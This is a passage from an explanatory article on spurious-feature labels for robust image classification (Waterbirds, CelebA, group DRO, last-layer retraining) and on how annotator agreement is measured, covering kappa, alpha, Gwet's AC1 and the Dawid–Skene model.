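# Agreement between annotators on spurious-feature labels, and its effect on robust training

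## What is a spurious-feature label, and what is it used for?

An image classifier is a model that learns from labelled photographs to sort new ones into classes, such as waterbirds and landbirds. Training photographs usually contain patterns besides the one their collectors care about. For example, seabirds mostly appear in front of the sea, so a model can classify many photographs correctly by recognising the sea. A *spurious feature* is a visual feature, like the sea, that tends to occur with a class but is not part of the object. *Core features* are part of the object, like a bird's bill and webbed feet.

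The problem also occurs in images of things other than birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) cite two examples in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. In ImageNet, a large image collection, most photographs of the tench, a freshwater fish, show a fisherman holding it. In medicine, networks for detecting pneumonia relied on hospital-specific metal tokens visible in the chest X-rays.

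A *spurious-feature label* records whether an image contains a given spurious feature. Researchers also call it a domain label, an attribute label or, when it is combined with the class label, a group annotation. Several widely used methods take these labels as input to train robust classifiers, which stay accurate when the spurious feature no longer appears with its usual class. The performance of these methods therefore depends partly on who or what supplied the labels and on whether a second annotator would have agreed.

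### Waterbirds and CelebA

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds to study the problem under controlled conditions. They cut birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset and pasted them onto backgrounds from Places, a collection of scene photographs. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. A background counts as water if its Places category is "ocean" or "natural lake", and as land if it is "bamboo forest" or "broadleaf forest". In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background.

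Each image in Waterbirds has a *class label*, the bird type that the model must predict, and a spurious-feature label, the background. Images that share both labels form a *group*, and Waterbirds has four. The two *minority groups*, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, are small because they break the usual pairing of bird type and background.

| Dataset | Class | Spurious feature | Training images | Validation | Test |
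|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | land | 3,498 (73.0%) | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | landbird | water | 184 (3.8%) | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird | land | 56 (1.2%) | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird | water | 1,057 (22.0%) | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | not blond | female | 71,629 (44.0%) | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | not blond | male | 66,874 (41.1%) | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | blond | female | 22,880 (14.1%) | 2,874 | 2,480 |
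| CelebA | blond | male | 1,387 (0.9%) | 182 | 180 |

These counts come from LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, with one correction. That paper lists 2,225 test landbirds per background, but the total of 6,993 validation and test images given in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) requires 2,255. Kirichenko and colleagues list the four training sizes in reverse order, which would make landbirds on water the smallest group instead of waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues released the script that assembles the images, but they warn that rerunning it produces a slightly different dataset because the random seeds differ.

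Suppose a classifier ignores the bird and labels an image "waterbird" whenever it detects water. It gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, which is 95%, but it gets every image in both minority groups wrong. Because average accuracy almost completely hides this failure, researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. It is the minimum of P(prediction = y | class = y, feature = s) over all pairs of class y and spurious feature s, and for this classifier it is zero. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* that overall accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy, however the mix of groups changes between training and use.

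In the validation and test sets of Waterbirds, half of each class appears on each background. Sagawa and colleagues chose this split so that the rare groups would have enough images to measure performance on them. They could do this only because they made the images themselves.

CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, is the other standard case. The class is blond or non-blond hair and the spurious feature is gender, both taken from the dataset's attribute list. Nobody set the proportions, and the correlation differs from the one in Waterbirds. Only 2% of the men in the training set are blond, so for men, gender nearly determines the class. Being a woman is weak evidence for blond hair, since only 24% of the women are blond, and non-blond women are the largest group. CelebA has one very small group, blond men, while Waterbirds has two.

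### How training methods use the labels

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the model to minimise its average loss over the training images, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. It uses only class labels. Since every image has the same weight, landbirds on land account for 73% of the average and waterbirds on land for about 1%. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, until it classified nearly every training image correctly, including those in minority groups. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0% and 41.1%. The network had fitted the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set without learning a rule that worked reliably on new ones.

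Group balancing gives each group equal influence, which requires a spurious-feature label on every training image. One version, downsampling, discards images from the larger groups until all groups match the smallest. On Waterbirds that would leave 4 × 56 = 224 images. Another version, upweighting, keeps every image and multiplies its loss by n / (k × n_g), where n is the number of training images, k the number of groups and n_g the size of the image's own group. A waterbird on land then has a weight of about 21, and a landbird on land about 0.34. Stromberg and colleagues prove that the two procedures lead to the same solution with unlimited data. In their experiments downsampling gave more variable results, as expected after discarding most of a dataset. Sagawa and colleagues upweighted by drawing training images from each group with equal probability. Their worst-group accuracy was 88.0%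 on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 63.7% and 47.8% for standard models they tuned over the same range of settings.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) needs the same labels on the same images but does not fix the weights in advance. It replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over models θ: the maximum over groups g of (average loss of θ on group g).

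In the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues, every group has a weight, and the weights sum to one. For each training example, the algorithm multiplies the weight of the example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, rescales all the weights, and then updates the model by an amount proportional to that group's weight. Groups with high loss come to dominate training, whatever their size. This alone does little for a large network, because a network that fits every training image has almost no loss on any group. With default settings, group DRO scored 41.1% on CelebA, the same as standard training. The method worked well only when Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from fitting the data perfectly. A strong penalty on large parameters raised the CelebA figure to 86.7%, and stopping training early had a similar effect. Because small groups overfit more, they also tried adding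 C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant chosen in tuning. This raised Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. The correction uses the labels a second time, to count the examples in each group.

Last-layer retraining starts from a model that has already gone through standard training. Kirichenko and colleagues motivate it with an experiment in which they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. A network trained on Waterbirds scored 73.8% on the worst group of ordinary test images and 93.7% once the backgrounds were gone. Even a network whose training set contained no minority-group images at all went from 38.4% to 94%. Their reading is that the network has learned the core features well enough, and that the fault lies in its final layer, a linear classifier that combines features into a decision and gives the background too much weight.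 (These networks had earlier training on ImageNet, but Kirichenko and colleagues report similar findings on other datasets without it.)

The remedy is to keep the features fixed and refit only that final layer on data with equally large groups. Kirichenko and colleagues, who call the original version deep feature reweighting, draw this data from half of the validation set. They take all images from the smallest group and an equally large random sample from each of the others, which gives roughly 91 images per group for CelebA. They then fit a logistic regression on the network's features for each of ten such draws and use the average as the new last layer. The long first stage of training needs no spurious-feature labels, so an annotator has to label only the held-out images. With a slightly simplified procedure, LaBonte and colleagues reached 92.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and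 87.0% on CelebA.

The labels are also used for tuning, which means choosing settings such as penalty strength or when to stop training. In their main comparison, Sagawa and colleagues stopped training each method at the point where its worst-group accuracy on the validation set was highest. They did this for standard training too, so the labels influenced even the models that were trained without them. The CelebA results compiled in *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) give an idea of how much such tuning helps. In these results, *Just Train Twice* (2021), which trains without group labels, has a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% when group labels guide the tuning and 40.6% when they do not.

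Testing always requires spurious-feature labels, because computing worst-group accuracy means knowing which group each test image belongs to. In CelebA, the worst group is often the 180 blond men in the test set, and a single image changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

### Where the labels come from

The easiest way to get spurious-feature labels is from the construction of the dataset. In Waterbirds, the background label comes from the Places category of the scene behind the bird, without anyone judging the image. The label records this procedure exactly, but it may not match what a viewer would say. A photograph from the "natural lake" category can show a good deal of shore and forest, and the bird may cover part of the water.

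Constructing a dataset does not guarantee clean class labels either. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found landbirds labelled as waterbirds because of similar species names, and Places scenes that already contained a bird before another was pasted in. They relabelled the landbirds and removed the scenes. On the corrected data, their standard model had a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, which they compared with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues reported. We can't credit the whole difference to the corrections, because the 60% came from a network trained for 300 passes over the data with default settings. On uncorrected images, Kirichenko and colleagues got 73.8% from standard training, and LaBonte and colleagues got 81.9% from a version that balances only the two classes.

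Metadata can supply the labels when someone has already recorded the relevant fact for another purpose. Sagawa and colleagues mention patient demographics in medicine and experimental batches in biology as groupings that researchers can specify beforehand. Most features of ordinary photographs have no such record, so human annotators have to look at the images. Stromberg and colleagues suspect that these spurious-feature labels contain errors about as often as class labels do, because the two are often interchangeable. In CelebA, for example, hair colour and gender are entries in the same list, and a researcher could just as well predict gender and treat hair colour as spurious. This guess about error rates is plausible, but it is not a measurement.

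A model can also produce the labels. The method of Stromberg and colleagues first trains a heavily restricted linear classifier on the unbalanced data, on the assumption that it will pick up mainly the spurious features. The method then labels the images this classifier gets wrong as minority and the rest as majority. These labels record only whether an image seems to go against the usual pattern, not which feature is present.

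### Three questions for annotators

"Labelling spurious features" can mean deciding whether a feature is spurious for a class, whether it is present in a particular image, or where in the image it is.

A spurious-feature label describes the relation between a feature and a class, not any particular image, so in Waterbirds one decision about backgrounds covers the whole dataset. That decision depends on what the class name means and what counts as fair evidence for it, so people can look at the same photographs and disagree. For example, Kirichenko and colleagues note that most ImageNet photographs of butterflies also show flowers. Someone might call the flowers spurious because a butterfly on a brick wall is still a butterfly. Someone else might accept them as good evidence and cite Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, who object to discarding context altogether because human vision relies on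 it. The designer's choice can also be useful without being exactly right. When Sagawa and colleagues gave group DRO the attribute "wearing lipstick" instead of gender, along with four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 78.9%, not far below the 86.7% it reached with gender.

A spurious-feature label records whether a spurious feature is present in a particular image. Group balancing, group DRO and last-layer retraining all use these labels. They assume that the feature is spurious, since someone must have chosen it before annotators could look for it.

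A location label marks a region of the image. The bird outlines that Sagawa and colleagues used for cutting and pasting are labels of this type, and some newer methods depend directly on such labels. For instance, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses 287 hand-labelled masks that mark patches of Waterbirds images as bird or background. These masks train a detector to separate the two across the full training set. Location labels hardly make sense for some features, such as gender in a CelebA portrait, which has no outline. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also observe that a spurious feature may lie on the object itself.

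Annotators can agree on one of these questions and disagree on another. Two annotators may agree that water is spurious for waterbirds but disagree about whether a photograph of a flooded forest counts as showing water. They may both report a fisherman in every picture of a tench, while one considers him irrelevant and the other thinks that being held up by an angler is a fair clue to the kind of fish. Even if they agreed on that, they could still draw the boundary differently where his fingers close around the fish.

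## How is agreement measured, and what does it say about label errors?

*Inter-annotator agreement* is how often people who label the same items independently give the same label, for example when two people each note whether a photograph shows water. Measuring it takes only a second annotator. An *error rate* is the share of labels that differ from a stated reference truth, so measuring it requires knowing the truth, which the annotators' labels are usually meant to supply. Researchers therefore report agreement much more often than error rates, and readers tend to confuse the two. Agreement determines the error rate under some assumptions, but those assumptions often fail for photographs.

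### Two annotators

Percentage agreement, P_o, is the share of images on which the labels match. Its weakness is that some labels would match even if nobody looked at the images. A University of York teaching page, *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, gives an example in which two observers agree on 68% of subjects even though their ratings are statistically independent, meaning that neither observer's ratings carry information about the other's. That does not look much worse than the 80% agreement of another pair in the same example.

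The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960). Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement P_e that independent labels would produce:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_e = p_A × p_B + (1 − p_A) × (1 − p_B).

Here p_A and p_B are the shares of images that annotators A and B mark "present". Kappa is 1 if all labels match, 0 if they match as often as independent labels would, and negative if they match less often. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which Meg marks two items out of ten, Owen marks four, and their labels match on six. Independent labels with the same shares would match 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 56% of the time, almost as often as the 60% observed, so kappa is 0.04 / 0.44, or about 0.09.

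Cohen's kappa is suitable when the same two people label every image. It uses each person's own rate of choosing "present", so the two rates can differ.

### More annotators and missing labels

Large labelling projects often collect several labels per image from a changing pool of workers. Fleiss (1971), in *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters*, extended kappa to this case. The number of labels per image must be constant, but the people may differ from one image to the next. If r annotators label an image and a of them say "present", the agreement on that image is the share of annotator pairs that match:

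P_i = [a(a − 1) + (r − a)(r − a − 1)] / [r(r − 1)].

With three annotators, a unanimous image scores 1 and a two-to-one split scores 1/3. The average over all images is P_o. Because there are no fixed individuals, the expected agreement uses a single share p, the proportion of "present" among all labels, and P_e = p² + (1 − p)². The rest of the formula is the same as Cohen's. (With only two annotators, Fleiss' kappa equals an older coefficient, Scott's pi, and not Cohen's kappa.)

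Krippendorff's alpha also works when some images have more labels than others. Its general form is α = 1 − D_o / D_e, the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance and subtracted from one. For a present-or-absent label this becomes

α = 1 − (n − 1) × o / (n₀ × n₁),

where n counts the labels on images that have at least two, n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of "absent" and "present" among them, and o measures the mismatches. An image with m labels, a of them "present", adds a(m − a) / (m − 1) to o. Dividing by m − 1 makes each label count once, however many others there are to compare it with. An image with a single label drops out. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four observers sort twelve items into five categories and leave out 7 of the 48 possible labels. One remaining label has no partner, and the other 40 give an alpha of 0.743.

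Menzner and Leidner (2026) show in *Multi-Label Agreement* that alpha matches the pooled coefficient, Scott's or Fleiss', apart from a small-sample adjustment that vanishes as the number of labels grows. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures for language data, is therefore not quite right to equate alpha with Cohen's kappa when there are two annotators and no missing labels. For Meg and Owen, Cohen's kappa is 0.091, the pooled coefficient is 0.048 and alpha is 0.095. With thousands of images and annotators who say "present" about equally often, the three are nearly the same.

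Annotators often work through a checklist of features. Agreement averaged over the whole list can be high even when they disagree about which features are present. In a worked example by Menzner and Leidner, three people label sentences for 31 types of bias. For one sentence, the first annotator picks two types that neither of the others picks, yet average agreement is 89% because all three leave most of the boxes empty. Adding more irrelevant types to the list would raise it further. For a list of possible spurious features, it is therefore safer to report agreement for each feature separately.

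### Drawn regions

When annotators outline a region instead of answering yes or no, the usual measure of agreement is *intersection over union*, which is the area that both outlines cover divided by the area that at least one covers. It is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that do not overlap.

Suppose two annotators each draw a square of 100 by 100 pixels around the same object, and one square lies 10 pixels further right and 10 pixels lower. The squares share 8,100 pixels and together cover 11,900, so intersection over union is 0.68. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the annotators agree on 92% of the pixels, but mostly because most pixels lie outside both squares, and intersection over union is meant to leave those out. The same shift on a square of 20 by 20 pixels gives an intersection over union of 0.14, so values for small and large objects are hard to compare. James makes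 a similar point about marked stretches of text, where scores depend so much on the set-up of the task that comparisons within one task are more informative than absolute values. James also describes the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, or 0.81 for the larger squares.

### Rare features

Kappa depends heavily on *prevalence*, the share of images that contain the feature. Suppose two annotators work independently and each mislabel 5% of the images with the feature and 5% of those without it. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time at any prevalence.

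If the feature is in half the images, each annotator says "present" half the time, so P_e is 50% and kappa is 0.405 / 0.5 = 0.81. If it is in 5% of images, each annotator says "present" on 9.5% of them, half correctly and half by mistake. P_e is then 0.095² + 0.905² = 82.8%, and kappa is 0.077 / 0.172, or about 0.45.

The statistician Kilem Gwet developed an alternative, AC1, for situations like this one. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, keeps the form of kappa but replaces the expected agreement:

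AC1 = (P_o − P_g) / (1 − P_g), where P_g = 2p(1 − p)

and p is again the pooled share of "present" labels. With q categories instead of two, P_g is the sum of p_k(1 − p_k) over the categories, divided by q − 1. The formula works for two or more annotators. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) points out, P_g can never exceed 0.5, and it shrinks as one label becomes rare. In the example with 5% prevalence, P_g is 17.2% and AC1 is about 0.89.

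The table gives the expected counts for 10,000 images. In the last column, two annotators each mark a random 5% of the images "present" without looking at them.

| | Feature in half the images, 5% errors | Feature in 5% of images, 5% errors | Random labels, 5% "present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "present" | 4,525 | 475 | 25 |
| Only A says "present" | 475 | 475 | 475 |
| Only B says "present" | 475 | 475 | 475 |
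| Both say "absent" | 4,525 | 8,575 | 9,025 |
| Percentage agreement | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.81 | 0.885 | 0.895 |
| Agreement on "present" | 90.5% | 50% | 5% |

The last row shows how often one annotator marks an image "present" when the other does. It is twice the number of images that both mark "present", divided by the total number of "present" labels from both.

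A prevalence of 5% is normal for this subject: it is the share of mismatched backgrounds within each class of the Waterbirds training set. For independent annotators with error rate e and prevalence v, Gwet's general equation for kappa reduces to

κ = (1 − 2e)² v(1 − v) / [(1 − 2e)² v(1 − v) + e(1 − e)].

In the training set, 26% of the images show water, so annotators who each mislabel 5% of the images would have a kappa of 0.77 over all the images. Within either class, their kappa would be only 0.45. Reporting only the first figure would hide the low kappa within each class, where group methods use the labels to identify the minority images.

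### Which coefficient to report

Gwet's case for AC1 starts with an example in which two raters judge whether each of 125 people has a certain trait. Both say "yes" for 118 people, and they disagree about the other seven. They agree on 94.4% of the people, but Scott's pi is −0.03. Gwet regards this as a paradox because the raters intuitively seem reliable.

Gwet argues that kappa and pi treat every rating as though it could match by chance, when only guesses can. In his model, an annotator either knows the answer and is right, or guesses with a fair coin. When one or both annotators guess, they agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often people guess, so Gwet approximates it by 4p(1 − p), reasoning that lopsided labels are a sign of little guessing. P_g is half of that. He aims to estimate what he calls the true reliability, which is the share of images on which both annotators know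 the answer, after removing the images on which they agree by luck. For annotators with 5% errors, who guess on 10% of images, it is 0.81 / 0.905 = 0.895 at any prevalence. By that standard, an AC1 of 0.885 is nearly right and a kappa of 0.45 is much too low. In Gwet's simulations with a prevalence of 95%, where each rater guessed 5% of the time, kappa fell short of the true reliability by 32% to 39% on average, and AC1 by less than 1%.

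Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that Gwet chose the target to suit his own model, so his coefficient naturally lands closer to it. They add that 2p(1 − p) is the rate at which independent annotators would *disagree*. As a result, for a fixed percentage agreement, AC1 rises as the feature becomes rarer, even though high agreement becomes easier to reach by chance. In one example, two raters each say "yes" to 90% of cases and disagree on 20%, the largest disagreement possible with those shares. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

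The random annotators in the table seem to me to decide against AC1 for rare spurious features, because their AC1 is slightly higher than that of people who are right 95% of the time. Someone who knew that Gwet's guessing model was true could read AC1 as he intends, but a high AC1 is no evidence that the model is true. Kappa describes the labels on a particular collection of images, not the skill of the people who made them. That limitation matters less here, because group methods depend on the labels themselves and use them to find rare images. In the second column, half the images that an annotator with a 5% error rate marks "present" do not contain the feature, and a kappa of 0.45 reasonably reflects that.

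Sampling noise is a better reason to be wary of kappa. In Gwet's simulations with 95% prevalence and 100 subjects, kappa had a variance of 0.025, or a standard deviation of 0.16, compared with about 0.03 for AC1. A kappa from 100 images is close to useless when only about five contain the feature. Labelling more images helps, and so does including extra images from the minority groups, as long as the researcher reports doing so, because kappa then describes the enriched sample.

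Recent papers handle the problem in ways that Vach and Gerke would reject. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, had two annotators check the outputs of each stage of a pipeline. Kappa was 0.000 for some subsets in which one annotator gave every item the same label. The paper treats this as an artefact and bases its claim of strong reliability on percentage agreement and AC1. Kappa must be zero in such cases, because P_o and P_e both equal the proportion of items to which the other annotator gave that label. But labels that never vary cannot distinguish one item from another, so zero is also a reasonable description of them. If nearly all the items were correct, the sample could not test whether the annotators would notice an incorrect one.

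### Verbal scales

Many papers describe agreement coefficients in words, using a scale from *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977) by Landis and Koch. A kappa from 0 to 0.20 is "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". As *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* (2020) notes, Landis and Koch admitted that these boundaries were arbitrary but recommended them as a guide for practitioners.

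On this scale, agreement falls from "almost perfect" in the first column of the table to "moderate" in the second, although the annotators make mistakes at exactly the same rate in both. A researcher using a fixed boundary would accept the annotators for a common feature and might dismiss them for a rare one, even though the difference comes entirely from the images.

Applying the scale to AC1 is worse, because the random annotators also come out as "almost perfect". *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), a study of personality-disorder diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote, did this early on, and Vach and Gerke report that many others followed. More recently, *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating events in video, reports 91% agreement on quality checks and an AC1 of 0.879, which it calls "substantial to near-perfect", citing Landis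 and Koch. Those checks may well be reliable, but two people who each rejected a random 5% of the items would score about the same. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) also warns that the verbal labels for kappa do not carry over to AC1.

Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose a coefficient before seeing the results, though they do not name a best one. They also advise reporting percentage agreement, the prevalence of each label and at least one alternative coefficient alongside the chosen one. For a single feature and two annotators, it is even better to report the four counts in the top half of the table, because a reader can calculate everything else from them.

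### From agreement to error rate

Suppose that two annotators make mistakes independently, and that each gives the wrong label with probability e whether or not the feature is present. The second condition is called *symmetric noise*. The annotators agree if both are right, with probability (1 − e)², or both are wrong, with probability e². Therefore

P_o = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e), and e = (1 − √(2P_o − 1)) / 2.

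Agreement of 90% implies an error rate e of 5.3%, while 95% implies 2.6% and 80% implies 11.3%. When errors are rare, e is only slightly more than half the disagreement rate, because nearly every disagreement comes from a single mistake. The equation has a second solution, 1 − e, in which both annotators are wrong 94.7% of the time and still agree on 90% of images. We can usually rule this out, but only by using what we know about people, not from the agreement rate alone.

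If the annotators have different error rates e_A and e_B, agreement is 1 − e_A − e_B + 2e_A e_B. Two people who agree on 90% of images might each be wrong on 5.3%, or one might make no errors and the other might be wrong on 10%. Their labels alone are not enough to tell these cases apart, though the average error is about 5% in both.

Errors are often asymmetric, because annotators overlook a feature more easily than they imagine one. Suppose a feature is in 5% of images, and each annotator independently misses it in 40% of those but never reports it where it is absent. They agree on all the images without the feature and on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the images with it, so overall agreement is 97.6%. The formula gives an error rate of 1.2%, but the actual rate is 2%. All the errors are on images with the feature, where 40% of the labels are wrong.

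Shared mistakes do more damage. Photographs differ in difficulty, and a glistening mudflat that looks like water to one person will probably look like water to the next. Let b be the probability that both annotators are wrong about the same image. With only two possible labels they disagree exactly when one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate D is 2e − 2b. It follows that

e = D/2 + b.

Measuring agreement gives D but not b. Assuming that annotators err independently means assuming b = e². Without that assumption, 90% agreement means that the average error rate is at least 5%, and nothing in the labels rules out a much higher rate.

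For example, suppose that 8% of the images contain wet sand that both annotators mistake for water, and that each annotator independently mislabels 2% of the remaining images. They agree on 96.4% of all images, and the formula gives an error rate of 1.8%, although the actual rate is 9.8%.

When annotators discuss their disagreements and settle on a final label, as the two in *Move Fast and Mend Things* did, they correct many of the mistakes that only one of them made, but they don't revisit the images on which both were wrong. To find those mistakes, a researcher has to compare a sample of the labels, including some on which the annotators agree, with outside evidence, such as a record of where each photograph was taken or an examination by an expert.

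### Majority voting

A simple way to reduce errors is to collect an odd number of labels per image and keep the most common one. With three annotators the result is wrong if two or three of them are wrong:

3e²(1 − e) + e³.

If each annotator errs 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote of three is wrong 2.8% of the time and a majority vote of five is wrong 0.86% of the time. Going from one annotator to three lowers the error rate by 7.2 percentage points, while going from three to five lowers it by about 1.9 points for the same added cost.

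These figures assume that annotators make errors independently. In the wet-sand example, single annotators are wrong on 9.8% of images, almost the same rate as in the case above, but three votes only reduce that to 8.1%. More votes cannot bring it below 8%, because everyone sees water in the same places. Voting can even make a particular image more likely to be mislabeled. If 60% of annotators would get it wrong, the majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, and the majority of five 68%.

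A majority vote also gives every annotator the same influence. Suppose one careful annotator errs on 2% of images and two careless ones each err on 20%. If they err independently, the majority is wrong on 4.6% of images. The researcher would do better to use only the careful annotator's labels, but would need to know which annotator that is.

### The Dawid–Skene model

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate annotators' error rates from the labels themselves. Their motivating example was several clinicians taking the same patient's history and getting answers that did not always match. Applied to spurious-feature labels, their model assumes that each image has one true label and that annotators make mistakes independently given that label. Each annotator j has a sensitivity s_j, the probability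 of saying "present" when the feature is there, and a specificity t_j, the probability of saying "absent" when it is not.

If we knew the true labels, we could count each annotator's mistakes. If we knew the annotators' accuracies, we could work out the probable true labels. The algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between the two:

1. For each image i, set q_i, the estimated probability that the feature is present, to the share of annotators who said "present".
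2. Estimate the prevalence v as the average of all q_i. Estimate s_j by adding up q_i over the images that annotator j marked "present" and dividing by the sum of q_i over all the images j labelled. Estimate t_j in the same way from 1 − q_i and the images j marked "absent".
3. Recalculate each q_i from these estimates. Let F_i be the product of s_j for every annotator who said "present" and 1 − s_j for every one who said "absent". This is the probability of the image's labels if the feature is there. Let G_i be the product of 1 − t_j and t_j respectively, the probability of the same labels if it is not. By Bayes' rule, q_i = vF_i / [vF_i + (1 − v)G_i].
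4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable under the model as before, but the process can stop at a solution that is not the best.

As an example of step 3, suppose the algorithm has correctly estimated the careful annotator's accuracy at 98% and that of the two careless ones at 80% each. The careful one says "present" and the other two say "absent". If the feature is in half of all images, the odds in favour of "present" are (0.98/0.02) × (0.2/0.8)² = 3.06, a probability of 75%. The careful annotator now outweighs the other two whenever they disagree, and the error rate drops from 4.6% to 2%. If the feature is in only 5% of images, the same three labels give a probability of 14%, because it is then more likely that the careful annotator made a mistake than that the other two both missed the feature.

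The method needs at least three annotators because with two, the model has more unknowns than the data can determine. Two annotators can produce four combinations of labels, whose proportions sum to one, so only three of the proportions are independent. The model has five unknowns: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities. With three annotators, there are eight combinations, hence seven independent proportions, and seven unknowns. Even then, swapping "present" and "absent" throughout gives a second solution that fits equally well, though starting from the vote shares normally leads to the sensible one. Sensitivity is also hard to estimate when the feature is rare. With 1,000 images and a prevalence of 5%, the sensitivity estimates depend on about 50 images, which the algorithm cannot identify with certainty.

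Dawid and Skene's model allows for asymmetric errors and for error rates that differ between annotators, but it still assumes that annotators make errors independently. If everybody mistakes wet sand for water, the fitted model treats "water" as the true label for those images and counts the annotators' answers as correct. The estimated error rates will be around 2%, much as in the calculation from two annotators.

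### Ambiguous images

The images discussed so far each had a true label that annotators could get wrong, but a photograph of a reed bed with a few wet patches may not have one. People can look at it carefully, see the same things, and still disagree on whether the background is water. Menzner and Leidner separate this kind of disagreement from annotation error and recommend preserving it for later analysis. James also argues that disagreement is more than noise and that merging the labels can erase legitimate differences in judgement.

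A single agreement figure cannot distinguish mistakes on clear images from disagreement over ambiguous ones. For example, two annotators would agree on 90% of the images in either of two very different collections. In the first, all images are clear and each annotator independently mislabels 5.3% of them. In the second, 80% of the images are clear and always labeled correctly, while the other 20% are so ambiguous that each annotator effectively picks one of two labels at random.

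Ten labels per image would distinguish the two collections. A five-to-five split would occur in fewer than one image in 10,000 in the first collection, and in about one in 20 in the second. So if disagreements are concentrated on particular images rather than spread across all of them, carelessness is not the main cause. Asking the same people again also helps, since someone who pressed the wrong key will probably answer differently the second time, while someone who thinks a reed bed is land will probably give the same answer.

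Such a consistent difference may come from the instructions rather than the image. If annotator A counts marshes as water and annotator B does not, A will mark water as "present" more often overall, and the disagreements will be concentrated on marshes. Adding a sentence about marshes to the guidelines can remove these disagreements. Menzner and Leidner note that labelling guides usually go through several rounds of trial annotation and revision for this reason. The resulting higher agreement shows that annotators are following the same rule, but that rule may not draw the distinction that matters for the trained model.

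Methods for combining labels hide ambiguity. A majority vote records a six-to-four split as "present". The Dawid–Skene model can turn the same split into near certainty. If ten annotators are each 90% accurate and the feature is in half of all images, the odds that it is present are 9² = 81 to 1, a probability of 99%. This is correct if the image has a definite answer and four annotators made mistakes, but misleading if the image is ambiguous. The share of annotators who said "present" describes an ambiguous image more faithfully, and some training methods can use such *soft labels* directly.

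Group balancing and group DRO, in their standard forms, need each image to belong to one group, so someone has to set a rule for assigning images to groups. For example, a background might count as water if water covers at least a tenth of it. Under that rule, the reed bed has a true label again, and an annotator can be wrong about it. If the threshold were a third, the same answers could have a different error rate.

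## Do people agree on which features are spurious for a class?

Crowd workers have voted on which features are spurious for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with five votes per feature. The researchers reported the majority decisions but not how often workers agreed. The few sets of votes they printed suggest that some disagreements were about where a feature was in the image. An early trial also showed that rewording the question workers were asked can reverse the verdict.

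### The Salient ImageNet study

Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Salient ImageNet*, wanted to find spurious features that models really use, without asking people to guess them in advance. They started from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a network that learned from images altered slightly to mislead it. The units of such a network tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise. Its second-to-last layer has 2,048 units, which Singla and Feizi call neural features. The importance of a feature for a class is its average contribution to the last layer's score for that class:

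(average activation over training images that the network assigns to the class) × (the feature's weight in the class score).

Singla and Feizi kept the five most important features for each of 232 classes, which gave 1,160 class-feature pairs. They chose the classes on which two networks did best or worst, so the 232 are not a random sample of ImageNet classes.

Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then judged each pair. One panel showed the five images that activated the feature most. Each image came with a heatmap marking in red the pixels the feature responded to, and an altered version that amplified what the feature detects. A second panel described the class with its name, a broader category, a dictionary definition, Wikipedia links and three photographs. Workers said whether the highlighted attribute was part of the main object, a separate object or the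 background, gave a reason, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

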